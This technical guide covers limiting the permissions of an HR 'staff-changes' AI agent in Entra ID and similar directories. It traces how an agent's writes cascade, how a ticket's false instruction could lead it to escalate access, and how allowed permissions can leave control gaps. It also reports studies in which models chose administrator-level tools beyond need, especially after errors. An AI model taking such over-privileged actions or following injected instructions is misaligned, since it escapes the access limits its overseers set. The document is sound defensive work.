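1. List every operation the agent performs, including reads.
2. Find the narrowest permission for each operation.
3. Restrict which accounts and groups that permission covers.
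4. Keep write permissions away from the part of the system that only needs to read.
5. After a few months, remove the permissions the agent has not used.

Most of the difficulty lies in steps 2 and 3, because a directory rarely offers a permission that fits one task exactly.

### Matching permissions to operations

The agent makes four kinds of write, and it also looks up accounts and lists each leaver's groups. Microsoft publishes a reference to every delegated and application permission on Graph, and the documentation for each operation lists the least privileged permission that works. Microsoft also lists the permissions it blocks for agent identities, so the table has a column showing whether each permission is blocked.

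| Operation | Narrowest Graph permission | What it covers | What the agent needs in a month | On the blocked list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an account and check its department | `User.Read.All` | 5,000 accounts | 65 accounts | No |
| List a leaver's groups | `GroupMember.Read.All` | Every group | The groups of 25 leavers | No |
| Change a department | `User.ReadWrite.All` | 5,000 accounts | 40 accounts | Yes |
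| Disable an account | `User.EnableDisableAccount.All`, with `User.Read.All` | 5,000 accounts | 25 accounts | Yes |
| End an account's sessions | `User.RevokeSessions.All` | 5,000 accounts | 25 accounts | No |
| Remove an account from a group | `GroupMember.ReadWrite.All` | Every group, except those that carry directory roles | About 250 memberships | Yes |

Microsoft revises these permissions, so the company should confirm each row in a test tenant by checking that the operation works with the permission and fails without it.

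Disabling accounts and ending sessions each have their own permission, but changing a department does not, so the agent needs `User.ReadWrite.All`, which Microsoft describes as full control of all user accounts. The two narrower permissions add nothing to a program that holds it, because the program can already disable anyone its user can disable. The company could therefore register separate programs for moves and departures. The departures program could not edit profiles, but the moves program could still disable accounts unless the signed-in person's role prevented it.

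Group removals fit even less well, because `GroupMember.ReadWrite.All` also allows adding people to groups, which the agent never needs to do. The company could use an ordinary script instead of the agent to go through the list of disabled accounts once a week and remove their group memberships. A weekly run would be enough because nobody can sign in to a disabled account to use its memberships. This would eliminate 250 of the agent's 340 monthly writes and the only permission that lets it add someone to the payroll group.

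The narrowest permission is sometimes too narrow for safe work. `User.ReadBasic.All` exposes little more than names, email addresses and photographs, which is enough to find an account called Priya. But if the company employs two Priyas, the agent needs `User.Read.All` to see their departments and tell them apart.

A narrow scope can require a very broad role. Suppose the company wants the agent to record leaving dates in Entra ID. Graph has a specific permission for this, `User-LifeCycleInfo.ReadWrite.All`. But according to *AgentIdentity.ReadWrite.All*, an entry in an online guide to Graph permissions, a program acting for a signed-in person can write the date only if that person is a Global Administrator. The agent's other scopes would then also operate with a Global Administrator's rights. For this one field, a script with the application permission would be safer, even though application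 permissions are usually broader.

### Restricting the accounts covered

Every user permission in the table covers the whole tenant, so the role has to limit which accounts the agent can act on. Microsoft explains in its guidance for automated programs that an organisation can create a custom role with chosen rights and assign it over an administrative unit, a named subset of the directory's users and groups.

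HR staff could put the month's 25 leavers in one of these units and the 40 people changing departments in another. One custom role would let the HR administrator disable accounts and end sessions in the leavers' unit, and another would let her edit job details in the movers' unit. The agent, acting for her, could change 65 accounts instead of the 4,950 that a help-desk administrator can change. If it misread the sentence about Priya and tried to disable her account, Entra ID would reject the request because Priya would be in the movers' unit.

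The arrangement works only if people the agent doesn't control decide who goes into each unit, because an agent that could edit the units could give itself access to any account. HR staff also have to keep the units up to date. If they put Priya in the wrong one, the agent can disable her account after all.

Old permissions can also defeat the arrangement. Microsoft warns that rights from separate grants add up and "the most permissive wins". If the HR administrator still holds the User Administrator role over the whole tenant from a previous job, the two units don't limit which users that administrator can manage. Likewise, a program with an application permission that covers every account keeps that permission when it is assigned a role over a small unit.

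Some accounts deserve protection from every such program. Entra ID has a stricter type of unit for this, the restricted management administrative unit. According to the permissions guide, an administrator or program can manage a user in one only with a role assigned over that unit. The company could put its 50 administrators there, and perhaps the finance director. Even an agent acting for someone with a tenant-wide role could not change their accounts.

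Units are less useful for group removals, because removing someone from a group changes the group's record. A unit for this task would have to include every group a leaver might belong to, which at most companies is nearly all of them.

### Separating reading from writing

A program with a write permission on users can also read them, as the name `ReadWrite` suggests. A read permission doesn't allow changes, so the company can give the language model a read-only connection and leave the writes to a second program with its own registration.

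For staff changes, the second program could be an ordinary script that the HR administrator signs in to. As in Vuppala's design for dashboard access, the model could look up Priya and propose a department move but would never hold a token that could change her account. If a line in a ticket led the model to request a password reset, the script would have no code to perform it.

The custom roles and units are still necessary because the second program's own permissions could be misused. Someone who stole its token could send Graph any request the token allowed, including requests the program never makes.

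### What an agent identity may hold

Three of the four writes need a permission on Microsoft's blocked list for agent identities. The list has 59 names and separate columns for the delegated and application forms, so a reviewer should check the column for the form the company intends to grant. Several are read permissions, such as `Chat.Read.All` and `BitlockerKey.Read.All`, which covers the recovery keys for encrypted disks. Even an administrator cannot approve a blocked permission. According to Microsoft's project notes from May 2026, Graph rejects the request with an error.

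Microsoft reasons that many administrative rights rely on a human administrator to act with care, whereas an agent might make an unexpected change quickly and at scale. However, it says `User.Read.All` may be acceptable for an agent that reads every profile.

An agent identity can therefore do the reading for staff changes, but a separate program, registered as an ordinary application, has to do most of the writing. This moves the riskier work to an account type with fewer safeguards, but it is better to give write permission to a short program that follows fixed instructions than to a language model. A company that registers the whole agent as an ordinary application to avoid the blocks gets none of this benefit.

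Microsoft also limits which directory roles an agent identity can hold. The agent cannot be a Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator or User Administrator. It also cannot join a role-assignable group, whose members receive any directory role assigned to the group. Otherwise, an agent could get a blocked role by joining a group that holds it.

Microsoft used to prohibit custom roles for agent identities as well, but this seems to have changed. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page from the documentation change log that also covers Microsoft's read-only server, records that the guidance now allows them for both agent identities and agents' user accounts. The entries are short, undated summaries, so a company should test whether it can assign a custom role before designing a system that depends on one.

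If it works, this change would let the company give an agent identity a custom role for disabling accounts in the leavers' unit. A role can give a program access to Graph without a Graph permission, and nobody would need to sign in. The agent would reach only 25 accounts, far fewer than it could reach through a help-desk administrator with a tenant-wide role, so delegated access is not always the narrower choice. But the company would lose the person who watches the agent work, and it would first have to test whether Entra ID accepts the right to disable accounts in a role for an agent identity.

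Sign-in policies do not make up for a broad grant. According to the change log, Entra ID's Conditional Access policies for agent identities do not apply when the agent acts for a signed-in user, because Entra ID evaluates the user instead. A policy that blocks the staff-changes agent by name would have no effect while the agent is acting for the HR administrator.

### How well the blocks work

Microsoft's authorization guidance states that "tenant-wide write or control isn't allowed for agents". In June 2026, Compass Security published a test of which permissions Entra ID blocks for agents. It tried to assign an agent identity 1,041 permissions across 79 resources, which are services such as Microsoft Graph. Entra ID blocked 97 and allowed 944.

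The 944 are not alarming in themselves, because many permissions carry little risk. The more serious finding is that Compass rated six of the allowed permissions as dangerous or able to lead to control of the tenant. All six are application permissions on Graph:

- `RoleAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.Directory` and `RoleEligibilitySchedule.ReadWrite.Directory`, which concern who holds, or may activate, directory roles.
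- `PrivilegedAccess.ReadWrite.AzureADGroup`, `PrivilegedAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.AzureADGroup` and `PrivilegedEligibilitySchedule.ReadWrite.AzureADGroup`, which concern privileged access through groups.
- `Application.ReadUpdate.All`, which allows changes to applications, including new credentials for them.

Blocking permissions by name can leave similar ones available. Microsoft blocks `Application.ReadWrite.All`, but `Application.ReadUpdate.All` allows some of the same sensitive changes. A reviewer who checks only the blocked list would approve `Application.ReadUpdate.All`.

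Compass used two of the six in demonstrations and both worked, so the problem goes beyond the documentation. But the research took only about two weeks, the product was changing quickly, and Compass did not consider Conditional Access. Compass also assigned the danger ratings itself. Microsoft may have blocked some of the six since then, so anyone relying on the figures should repeat the test for the permissions that matter to them.

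Microsoft's list of allowed roles also conflicts with its statement. The list contains more than 80 roles, including Exchange Administrator, which manages the organisation's email system, and SharePoint Administrator. Both effectively give tenant-wide control of a service. Semperis assigned both to agents' user accounts in its tests and considers them among the most sensitive roles in practice, even though Microsoft does not mark them as privileged. Semperis sells directory security products, but Microsoft's list supports its finding.

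Microsoft also lets agents hold the Windows 365 Administrator role. Compass notes that this role can manage security groups, although Microsoft does not let agents hold the role meant for managing groups. An administrator whose agent cannot get `GroupMember.ReadWrite.All` might assign the Windows 365 role instead. An agent that only needs to remove leavers from groups would then also control the company's cloud PCs.

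The other is AI Administrator. In Compass's tests, someone with this role could change the credentials and owners of agent blueprints. According to a notice in Microsoft's *AI Admin RBAC updates*, the role can also approve permissions for the whole tenant, except application permissions on Graph. An agent with this role could therefore help decide what other agents may do.

An agent identity has none of the six permissions or these roles until someone grants them, so existing agents do not necessarily have this power. The blocks will stop an administrator from making an agent a Global Administrator by mistake, but permissions and roles that are not blocked may still be unsafe to approve. The staff-changes agent needs none of the six permissions, so an administrator should refuse any request for one and ask the developer about it.

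### Permissions inherited from a blueprint

A reviewer can also miss permissions that an agent identity inherits from its blueprint, the template that holds its credentials. According to Microsoft, a developer configures two lists on the blueprint. One, required resource access, declares the permissions the agent needs, and administrators see it when they approve the agent. The other names the services whose permissions the agent identities may inherit.

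The lists do not have to match. A program can later request a permission that is not on the first list. If an administrator consents and the second list includes the service, every agent identity made from the blueprint inherits the permission, and someone who reviews only the first list would not see it.

According to Microsoft, inherited permissions don't appear on the agent's own record, either in the admin centre or through Graph. The beta version that Semperis tested does show them, so that statement may be out of date. Decoding a token is still the safer check, because the token contains both inherited and directly granted permissions.

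Microsoft's documentation is also inconsistent about how finely a company can control inheritance. Its explanation of the feature describes a choice between passing on all the permissions granted for a service and passing on none. Its guide for administrators (Microsoft) recommends starting with a list of essential scopes, but Semperis found the option to list scopes only in the documentation for Graph's beta version.

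For an agent with write access, the company can avoid this uncertainty by turning inheritance off and granting permissions directly to the agent identity, so that they apply to that identity alone. Microsoft suggests leaving inheritance off for agents with sensitive permissions, so that each installation needs its own approval. This is a nuisance for a company with hundreds of identical agents, but adds little work for a company with a single staff-changes agent.

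### Removing unused permissions

The list of operations is a prediction, which a reviewer can check against a few months of logs. Graph can record the requests that programs send, and the reviewer can compare these with the permissions granted. The staff-changes agent does the same tasks every month, so it probably doesn't need a permission it hasn't used for three months. An agent that also handles an annual reorganisation needs a longer review period, because otherwise someone could remove a permission shortly before the agent needs it.

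Microsoft advises removing an unused inherited permission from both the blueprint's record in the tenant and the list of inheritable permissions. If a reviewer removes the permission from the record but leaves its service on the list, a later approval could pass the permission on again.

Compass's free tool EntraFalcon lists agents' direct and inherited permissions and rates about 80 permissions by risk. It helps a reviewer find the dangerous ones, but a permission rated low-risk may still be unnecessary.

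Microsoft is also previewing a policy for unused agents. According to the change log, it notifies the owner after 60 days without activity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. This would remove an abandoned trial agent, but not an unused permission on an agent in daily use.

### Active Directory, Okta and Google Workspace

Many companies keep their accounts in Active Directory on their own servers and copy them to Entra ID. Some fields on a copied account, such as business phone numbers, are read-only in Entra ID, and department changes usually have to be made in Active Directory. An agent for such a company needs rights in Active Directory, which divides them differently than Entra ID does.

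| Product | Limiting an agent to certain accounts | Limiting it to certain attributes | Do scopes narrow the signed-in person's rights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entra ID | Roles assigned over administrative units | Partly, through custom roles and a few specific scopes | Yes |
| Active Directory | Rights assigned over organisational units | Yes, down to one attribute | No, it has no scopes |
| Okta | Custom roles assigned over chosen users and groups | For some profile permissions | Yes |
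| Google Workspace | User-management rights assigned over organisational units | Not generally for a field such as department | Yes |

Active Directory offers the finest control over attributes. An administrator can let one account change only the department attribute, and only for users in one organisational unit (a container for accounts). This fits a department move better than anything in Graph. Permission to disable accounts is harder to limit, because the setting is stored in the same attribute as others, so write access to it also allows other changes, such as whether the password expires.

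Active Directory has no OAuth scopes, so a program that signs in as the HR administrator has all her rights. It is better to give the program a separate account with only the rights it needs for staff changes. The company then has to keep its own record of who asked for each change, because Active Directory will log only the program's account.

Okta combines scopes with administrative roles, much as Entra ID does. The scope for managing users, `okta.users.manage`, is broad, but custom roles can separate editing a profile from deactivating a user or clearing their sessions. A company can limit such a role to the members of certain groups.

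Okta also publishes an MCP server with tools for creating, updating and deactivating users. A company deploying the server chooses which scopes it requests, so for a first trial the company can leave out every scope that ends in `manage`. Connecting the server with all its scopes and a senior administrator's account would give a language model most of that administrator's rights in Okta.

Google Workspace lets a company create a role for suspending users and assign it over one organisational unit. Changing a user's department generally requires a broader right to update users, and rights over groups do not follow organisational units. The company should also be careful with domain-wide delegation, which lets a program act as any user in the organisation, within the approved scopes, without that user signing in. Despite its name, this is much closer to an application permission than to the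 delegated access described for the HR administrator if the program can choose to act as a senior administrator.

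## Tracing what one permitted write can change

A reviewer can use a list of scopes and roles to see which writes an agent may send, but not how those writes would indirectly affect other people's access. A write can also give the agent, or the person it acts for, a permission that nobody granted directly. Even an agent that can change only one attribute may cause both effects.

### One department change

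Suppose Daniel moves from Sales to Finance and the staff-changes agent records the move in Entra ID. Microsoft's *Update user* gives the form of the request:

```
PATCH /users/{id}
{ "department": "Finance" }
```

If the request succeeds, Graph returns `204 No Content`, a success code with an empty body. If the agent then read Daniel's account again, it would find only that his department is now Finance. It would have to predict the other changes or look for them elsewhere.

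Those changes start with rule-based groups, which Microsoft calls dynamic membership groups. Nobody maintains a list of members for such a group. It has a rule instead, and `user.department -eq "Sales"` takes in everyone whose department is Sales. When any attribute of a user changes, Entra ID evaluates every membership rule in the directory and adds or removes the user accordingly, Microsoft explains. Companies then attach licences, applications and sign-in policies to the groups. In this invented example, Daniel's move causes 11 further changes:

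| Further change | Number | What makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the groups Sales Staff and Sales Tools | 2 | Membership rules |
| Joins Finance Staff, Finance Tools and Finance Sign-in | 3 | Membership rules |
| Loses his accounts in the customer database and the quoting tool | 2 | Provisioning service |
| Gains accounts in the accounting and expenses applications | 2 | Provisioning service |
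| Loses a licence for sales forecasting software | 1 | Group-based licensing |
| Must use a company laptop to sign in | 1 | Conditional Access policy |

All of this is useful if Daniel really has moved. If the agent picked the wrong Daniel, a salesman loses access to his customer records and gains access to the accounts department's software. To fix this, an administrator has to correct his department and let the rules run again. She can't put him back in Sales Staff directly, because Entra ID doesn't let anyone add or remove members of a rule-based group by hand.

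### How the changes spread

Daniel loses the forecasting licence because the company attached it to Sales Staff. Entra ID gives a group's licences to everyone who joins and takes them from everyone who leaves, typically within minutes, according to Microsoft. He would keep the licence if he also had it through another group.

Microsoft's *Scenarios, limitations, and known issues using groups to manage licensing* warns that when an administrator edits a group's rule, people who no longer match it lose their licences, which may interrupt service and in some cases cause data loss. One write to a rule can therefore affect hundreds of people, so the number of writes an agent sends is a poor measure of how much it changes.

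The order in which Entra ID applies licence changes also matters. Practical 365's *Moving Group-Based Licensing to Microsoft 365 Admin Center Creates Some Challenges* describes an administrator replacing one licence with another for a whole group. If Entra ID tries to add the new licence before removing the old one, the addition fails because the two conflict. The removal can still go ahead, leaving people without a licence, and Microsoft 365 may then withdraw their mailboxes. Moving someone between two departments whose groups carry conflicting licences might fail in a similar way, so a company with such groups should test such a move.

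Microsoft's provisioning service treats leaving a rule-based group as a reason to remove the person's access to the application. It normally disables the account, but if the application cannot disable accounts, the service sends it a request to delete the account permanently. Daniel's account in the quoting tool, and perhaps his draft quotes, could then be deleted before anyone noticed that his department was wrong.

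Provisioning runs in cycles, so these changes arrive later than the others. Microsoft suggests letting the service run for 20 to 40 minutes when testing removals. Five minutes after the write, Daniel may be in the right groups but still have access to the quoting tool.

Group membership also determines which sign-in policies apply. The company's policy for Finance Sign-in requires a company laptop, so Daniel can no longer sign in from his own tablet. Any policy aimed at Sales Staff stops applying to him. If that policy blocked sign-ins from abroad, leaving the group would remove that restriction, so an agent that only removes people from groups can still give them more access.

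The chain may continue, because some membership rules depend on which licences a user holds. Microsoft's *Identify and resolve license assignment problems for a group* documents an error in which a cascade of such rules adds people to further groups and removes them again. A reviewer who stops at the first set of groups will miss these changes, so she has to check what depends on each new change until nothing else follows.

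Microsoft's August 2026 notice, *Microsoft Entra ID*, lists what can depend on rule-based membership: licences, sign-in policies, Teams and SharePoint access, automatically assigned access packages, and administrative units. Rules that use the `MemberOf` operator, which builds a group from the members of other groups, will stop updating after 3 November 2026, so some older traces will then be wrong. If Daniel stops qualifying for such a group after that date, he may stay in it and keep his access.

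### When 500 people change department

Suppose a manager asks the agent to move a sales team of twelve people to Finance. The agent searches for everyone whose department is Sales but doesn't filter by team. The search returns 500 people, a tenth of the company, and the agent sends a write for each of them. If each write causes the same changes as Daniel's, there are 5,500 downstream effects. The agent receives 500 success codes, as it would if all 500 people had really moved to Finance.

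Microsoft has three safeguards that might seem likely to stop this:

| Safeguard | On by default? | Threshold | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entra Connect Sync, which copies Active Directory accounts to Entra ID | Yes | More than 500 deletions in one export | Deletions of directory objects |
| Entra Cloud Sync, a newer way to copy them | No | The administrator chooses | Deletions of directory objects |
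| Provisioning service, which copies accounts to applications | No | The administrator chooses | Accounts the service would delete or disable |

Entra Connect Sync has the only default threshold of the three. Microsoft says that if an export would delete more than 500 objects, the tool stops it before deleting any and sends an email. A department change deletes nothing in the directory, so the faulty filter counts as zero deletions. Even exactly 500 deletions would pass. Microsoft advises setting the number to fit the organisation, and a company with 5,000 accounts should probably choose a much lower one.

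The provisioning safeguard is more useful here because it also counts disabled accounts, as Microsoft explains. Suppose the company had set a threshold of 100 for both the customer database and the quoting tool. Each was due to lose 500 accounts, so both provisioning jobs would go into quarantine until an administrator allowed or rejected the removals. This could hold back 1,000 of the 5,500 changes. The other 4,500 would continue because they are group, licence and policy changes and new accounts in the finance applications.

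The threshold also applies to each cycle separately. If the agent worked slowly enough that each cycle included only 50 of the people, ten cycles would remove all 500 from both applications without any cycle reaching 100. Slowing an agent down gives people more time to notice a mistake, but it can also keep that mistake below the threshold.

Microsoft's *Accidental delete prevention* notes a similar gap in Cloud Sync. Protecting groups from deletion does not protect their members, so a company also needs to set a deletion threshold for users.

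### Changes that begin in Active Directory

If the agent changes a user's department in Active Directory, synchronisation copies the new value to Entra ID, where it triggers the same membership rules. The consequences are no smaller, but they start later and in Entra ID rather than in the system that accepted the write.

Moving an account within Active Directory can also remove its cloud copy. Many companies arrange their organisational units by department and synchronise only some of them. An agent that changes Daniel's department might also move his account into the Finance unit. If the company does not synchronise that unit, Entra ID moves his cloud account to its recycle bin and suspends his licences, as Microsoft describes for any account that leaves the synchronisation scope. Entra ID permanently deletes the account after 30 days.

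Renaming a unit can do the same to everyone in it. An agent that renamed a unit with 400 accounts could remove all of them from the cloud directory with one write, and the default threshold would not stop it. Limiting an agent to department changes doesn't cover this risk if the agent can also move or rename units.

### Reachable permission

So far the agent's own permissions have stayed the same. They can also grow, because in a directory the records an agent edits are often the records that decide who may do what. Reachable permission is everything the agent could come to do by using the writes it is already allowed. A reviewer can work it out in rounds:

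1. Start with everything the agent can do now.
2. Add every permission that it could obtain with the writes on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 with the longer list.
4. Stop when a round adds nothing.

If *R*₀ is what the agent can do at the start, each round gives *R*ₙ₊₁ = *R*ₙ ∪ (whatever the agent can obtain through the writes in *R*ₙ). The reachable permission is the first *R*ₙ that equals *R*ₙ₊₁.

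Suppose the staff-changes agent holds `GroupMember.ReadWrite.All` so that it can remove leavers from groups, and the HR administrator it acts for may edit those groups. The agent is also connected to an application where employees request access to files. One ordinary group, Access Approvers, carries the approver role in that application. One path through the rounds would be:

| Round | What the agent gains | How |
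|---|---|---|
| Start | Adding and removing members of ordinary groups | An administrator approved it for removals |
| 1 | Membership of Access Approvers for the HR administrator | The agent adds her account |
| 2 | The approver role | The application gives it to every member of the group |
| 3 | Read access to the payroll archive | The agent requests access in her name and approves the request |
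| 4 | Nothing | Reading the archive allows no further writes |

Every check works correctly. Graph allows the agent to edit the group, and the application finds a genuine approver. But the person who approved a permission for removing leavers never considered the payroll archive. The table is incomplete, because round 1 also includes everything she could gain through every other ordinary group.

A reviewer should also trace what other people could gain. If a false instruction in a ticket leads the agent to add the ticket's author to Access Approvers, the author can then approve requests, even though the agent's own access hasn't changed.

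The agent can change who is in a group without having any permission over groups. Finance Staff has a membership rule that reads `department`, so the agent can add anyone whose department it may edit. At this company, `department` therefore controls access, even though it looks like a harmless label in a list of attributes.

This can also undermine the administrative units that limit which accounts the agent can change. Suppose HR staff fill the leavers' unit using a rule that includes everyone whose department is "Leavers". The agent may edit job details in the movers' unit and disable accounts in the leavers' unit. It could change Priya's department to "Leavers", wait for the rule to move her into the leavers' unit, and then disable her account. The rule should use an attribute that the agent can't edit.

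### Agents that join groups automatically

An agent with its own user account may gain access without sending any write. *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) describes a test of a common rule that is meant to include all member users. The author created a user account for an agent in a demonstration tenant and found that the rule matched both this account and an ordinary person's. The agent's account would therefore receive any licence or application access attached to a group with that rule.

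The test evaluated the rules through an interface that does not change any group, so it did not observe the account joining one. The result is still convincing because Microsoft's documentation now confirms that agents' user accounts can match rules for users. Those accounts cannot join groups that carry directory roles, and agent identities cannot join rule-based groups at all.

Adding one condition keeps agents' accounts out:

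```
-and (user.agentIdentityBlueprintId -eq null)
```

The blueprint field is empty for people, so they still match. A similar condition with empty quotation marks in place of `null` matched neither the person nor the agent. An administrator who made that mistake in a rule for all staff would empty the group and remove everyone's access through it.

### Can anyone prove that a permission is safe?

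Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no procedure, including working in rounds, can determine for every system what one permitted write can change. They described permissions as a table, the access matrix, with a row for each person or program and a column for each thing they might use. For example, the cell for the HR administrator and the payroll archive might contain "read".

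Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, changes the table by entering or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying rows and columns. A typical command lets the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. A right leaks if a command enters it in a cell that did not already contain it. A starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can make the right leak.

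Their proof uses a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build a permission system that copies any of these machines:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a row in the table, and each row owns the next, which keeps the cells in order.
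2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right, and so does the state of the machine.
3. Each instruction becomes a command that checks for these rights and replaces them. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new row.
4. The right that represents the final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state.

A procedure that could answer every safety question would therefore also predict every Turing machine, which is impossible.

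It may still be possible to check a particular directory. Harrison and colleagues stressed that the question can still be answered for individual systems and even whole classes of them. For example, if no command can create anything, a procedure always exists, although in the worst case it may be far too slow to use. They also found a procedure for systems in which each command makes only one change, but such systems are too simple to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later reported two errors in the original paper, one in the proof of how hard this simple case is.

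A suggestion in Harrison and colleagues' 1976 paper is more useful in daily work: remove the people you trust from the table before asking whether a system is safe. Otherwise nearly every system is unsafe in a trivial sense, because an owner can always give her own rights away. For the staff-changes agent, the company would leave out its global administrators, who can grant almost anything, and ask what could happen without their help. The agent has to stay in the table because it may follow an instruction from someone who shouldn't be giving it one.

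### A model with quick answers

Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, took the opposite approach and fixed the commands in advance. Their take-grant model draws permissions as a network, with people, programs and files as points and rights as arrows between them. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules for changing it:

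- **Take:** if Ann may take from Ben, she can copy any right that Ben has.
- **Grant:** if Ann may grant to Ben, she can give him any right that she has.
- **Create:** Ann can make something new and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove:** Ann can give up rights that she holds.

When every point is a person or program that can act, Ann can obtain a right over a file if someone already has that right and a chain of take or grant arrows connects that person to Ann. The arrows can point in either direction. For example, if Ann may only grant rights to Ben, she can't take his right to the file directly. But she can create a shared folder that she may take from and give Ben the right to put things into it. If Ben puts his right to the file there, Ann can take it.

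A computer can check these conditions in time proportional to the number of points and arrows in the network. Files and other passive points complicate the conditions, but the check remains just as fast. It stays fast even though people can create things without limit, because the four rules are simple enough that one analysis covers every case.

The answer assumes that everyone in the chain cooperates. This seems too pessimistic for an office where Ben would ask why Ann wants the file, but it is reasonable for AI agents, because a line in a ticket can be enough to make an agent cooperate. Snyder also studied theft, in which the holder of a right never grants it to anyone but may be "duped into participating" in other ways.

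### Attack-path tools

A real directory has more kinds of rule than take-grant, including membership rules, licences and approvals. But at any moment it holds a finite number of accounts, groups and permissions. If a reviewer considers only what already exists, and counts a permission as kept once the agent can obtain it, the rounds must eventually end, because each adds something from a finite list. This method may produce some false alarms, since using one permission might make the agent lose another. The reviewer also has to treat leaving a group as a possible gain, as with Daniel's sign-in policy.

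Attack-path tools automate much of this work. They model the directory as a network and search for routes from an ordinary account to the most powerful ones. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) traces the idea to a 2009 paper by Dunagan, Zheng and Simon on the "identity snowball attack", in which an intruder uses each account to gain control of the next. The best-known tool, BloodHound, has since made such searches standard practice in companies. A reviewer can start a search at the agent's account, or at the account of the person it acts for, to look for the permissions the agent could reach.

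A route the tool finds deserves attention even if nobody has ever used it. Finding no route is much weaker evidence, because the tool can follow only the kinds of connection it is built to recognize. It might show that the HR administrator can join Access Approvers but not what approvers can do inside the access-request application. This problem comes from missing data and has little to do with the undecidability proof.

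The gaps are probably larger for agents. Semperis' *Understanding and Preventing Entra ID Agent Identity Attacks* says that attack paths through Microsoft's agent identities are only beginning to surface, a fair caution about such a new product. A company should therefore add its own connections by hand. For each attribute the agent can write, the company can list the membership rules that use it and what the resulting groups allow.

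### Resources acquired while running

Such a list describes what exists today, but some agents might register a program, obtain a key or start a cloud computer as they work, and each of these can have permissions of its own. The 1976 proof relied on this kind of growth. Compass Security warns of a related danger with `Application.ReadUpdate.All`, since an agent that can add a credential to an existing program may be able to act as that program.

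Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, point out that approving an agent's request for a resource is not enough to control the access that comes with it. In their example, an agent asks for a cloud computer that it is allowed to create. The provider might return one that can read only the task's data, or one attached to an account with much broader rights. The request, price and receipt could be identical in both cases, so checking them would not reveal the difference.

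The proposal adds a second decision after the new resource arrives. A separate program, the broker, first quarantines the resource so the agent can't use it. The broker then finds out from the provider what the resource can do and compares this with the task's limits. If the resource passes, the agent gets a reference for requesting actions through the broker, but never the key itself. The broker also checks each later use.

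The limits can also cover combinations of permissions. A task might permit an agent to read sensitive data or to publish outside the company, but not both. Checking each permission separately would miss this, because each is acceptable alone. A budget can miss violations too. An agent allowed only one helper could register four free ones, or it could get a refund for a service while keeping its key.

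In tests of the rules across five resource types, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang also connected it to MCP tools and Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases started a container without authorisation.

These results show that the design can work as specified, but Zhu and Wang wrote the test cases themselves and used fixed calls rather than calls chosen by a model. Their guarantees also assume that every new resource passes through the broker and that the broker can determine everything that resource allows. The second assumption may be hard to meet in Entra ID, where Semperis found permissions missing from an agent identity's record. Zhu and Wang cite the 1976 result as the reason they do not claim to have solved the general problem.

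The staff-changes agent does not need such a broker. None of its four writes creates a program, a key or another agent, so the company can work out the agent's reachable permission in advance from its existing rules and groups. The company has to repeat this work when those rules or groups change, because a new group that uses `department` can give the agent more power without changing its permissions.

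## Limiting the agent to the task in hand

Tracing shows how far a permitted write can reach but does not reduce the number of accounts the agent can write to. The easiest remedy would be to add a sentence to the staff-changes agent's instructions telling it to use no more access than the task requires. Two experiments from 2026 measured how often models overstep when they have a choice, and the second also measured how much such an instruction helps.

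### Do models choose the weakest tool that works?

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks, and tests eleven models on it. In each task the model has six tools, each sufficient to finish the job. Three are ordinary tools, and the other three have more power than the job needs, for example because they use administrator access or skip an approval. In one task, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent can submit the enrolment through the student's adviser or use an administrator's tool that forces the entry and ignores the course rules.

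All six tools can do the task, so a model that picks a powerful one has chosen more power than the task requires. Two language models judged whether each tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then discarded the doubtful cases.

A choice counted as over-privileged if the model used a strong tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 per cent of the tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, did it in 64.9 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent.

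The test deliberately makes the first call to each ordinary tool fail with a temporary error, such as "service unavailable". A second call to the same tool works, and the strong tools work immediately. GPT-5.2 started with a strong tool in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. A model that seems careful while everything works may therefore switch to stronger tools during an outage.

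General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests, and both then refused far more of them. However, the over-privileged rate fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent in one model and rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent in the other. A request to enrol a student is harmless, so it gives the model nothing to refuse. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, but Qwen3-8B's rate was still 27 per cent.

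### Labelling the tools

A model might choose better if it knew how powerful each tool was. In a follow-up, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (October 2026) ran all 544 tasks on eight models with a label added to each tool's description. One task, recording an employee's new manager after a reorganisation, is close to directory work. A tool that makes the change through the normal HR system is labelled "write, cost 3/10". Another, which uses master credentials to change the manager in every company directory at once, is labelled "administer, cost 9/10".

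The labels reduced over-privileged choices on every model that made such choices at a measurable rate. The largest reduction was 19.3 percentage points, on Qwen3.5-397B. Labels giving each tool's typical response time did not reduce over-privileged choices on any model, so the extra text alone does not explain the effect.

On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed the use of a strong tool. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, as percentages of the 544 tasks, show this clearly:

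| What the model received | Used a strong tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a strong tool at any point | Finished without a strong tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4 | 77.2 | 18.8 |
| Labels | 19.1 | 73.0 | 21.5 |
| An instruction to prefer the least privilege | 9.9 | 53.5 | 39.5 |
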